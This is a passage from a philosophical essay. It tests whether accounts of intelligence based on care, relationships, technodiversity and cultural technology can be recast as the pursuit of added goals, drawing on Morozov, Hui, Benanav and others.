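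Another objection is that technologies can look more varied than they are. Tang told the forum that Japan, India and Taiwan have combined new technology with their own social traditions. One of her examples, India's publicly funded Agri Stack, has brought services and payments to more than 100 million farmers without bank accounts. In his closing reply, at More Dark Than Shark, Morozov doubts that India's system is a real alternative, because he thinks it mainly serves the country's own capitalists. Access to payments benefits farmers even if he is right, but Hui's proposal requires more than local versions of the same design.

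### Are these only further goals?

A defender of the identity claim can try to absorb all these accounts by saying that each only adds goals. This works best for care. A robot that counts the patient's pain as well as its own battery has more to achieve, but it still needs prediction and control to achieve it. Doctor and colleagues' account fits this reply easily, because they start from goal-directed behaviour and describe the bodhisattva's vow as a goal of enlarging one's goals. They do say care contrasts "to some extent" with controlling events to reach predefined goals, since the bodhisattva responds spontaneously. But an agent can act spontaneously on a goal it has had for years, as the father does when his baby chokes. Spivak's battery example raises the separate question of whose goal it is.

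The same reply answers most of the argument from technodiversity. Two societies may want different things and picture the world differently, while their members use the same abilities to get what they want. Hui could object that the words "agent", "environment" and "reward" belong to one tradition. That is a reason to check whether they distort Pao Ding's skill, but a vocabulary developed in one place can accurately describe things elsewhere, as the periodic table does.

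Relationships are harder to redescribe in terms of goals. Suppose a man has promised to attend his sister's wedding, but he could enable two strangers to keep their promises by staying away. If his goal were for people to keep as many promises as possible, he should stay away, yet most people would say he should go. Giving him the goal of keeping his own promises fixes this. But his sister can also release him from the promise, and it matters whether she does so freely or because he has tricked her. As with Habermas's villagers, the goal has to include the difference between persuading someone and manipulating them, and that difference matters because of the relationship.

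Farrell and his colleagues name no goal when they describe large models as cultural technologies, so the reply does not apply to their view. But their claim that these models are not intelligent agents is compatible with any account of what intelligence is. Someone who identifies intelligence with prediction and control could even say that a market does both, and that some of the intelligence belongs to the market as a whole.

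The reply is hardest to defend when a goal has not yet formed. Before the man in the stonefield sees his stone, he isn't trying to make a spear. A defender can say that he always wanted to eat well, and Morozov's admission that the man has long-term projects supports this. The child with the pointed board is a harder case. "Having fun" is consistent with turning the board into a boat or an aeroplane, or leaving it on the ground, so it doesn't explain why the child does one rather than another. As with the squirrel's food, a defender would have to name the goal beforehand, for example by predicting that children prefer toys slightly harder to make than their last one.

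A dispute about planning shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. The economist Aaron Benanav wants a society to guide investment by several values at once. Morozov, in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, describes this as a continuous "re‑weighing of efficiency, ecology, care, free time". Benanav complains that Morozov makes him sound as if he thinks society must fix its values in advance. Both agree that values change, but changing the weights of existing values differs from adding a new one. A planner with four values can calculate what follows from doubling the weight of free time, but no calculation with those four values can produce a fifth.

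For instance, hardly anyone thought of a dark sky as something a city should protect until electric lighting hid the stars. A defender can say that people had wanted pleasant surroundings all along and had discovered a new means to them. But streetlights were also meant to make surroundings pleasant, and that goal, like Ruth's good retirement, was too vague to settle how much darkness to keep.
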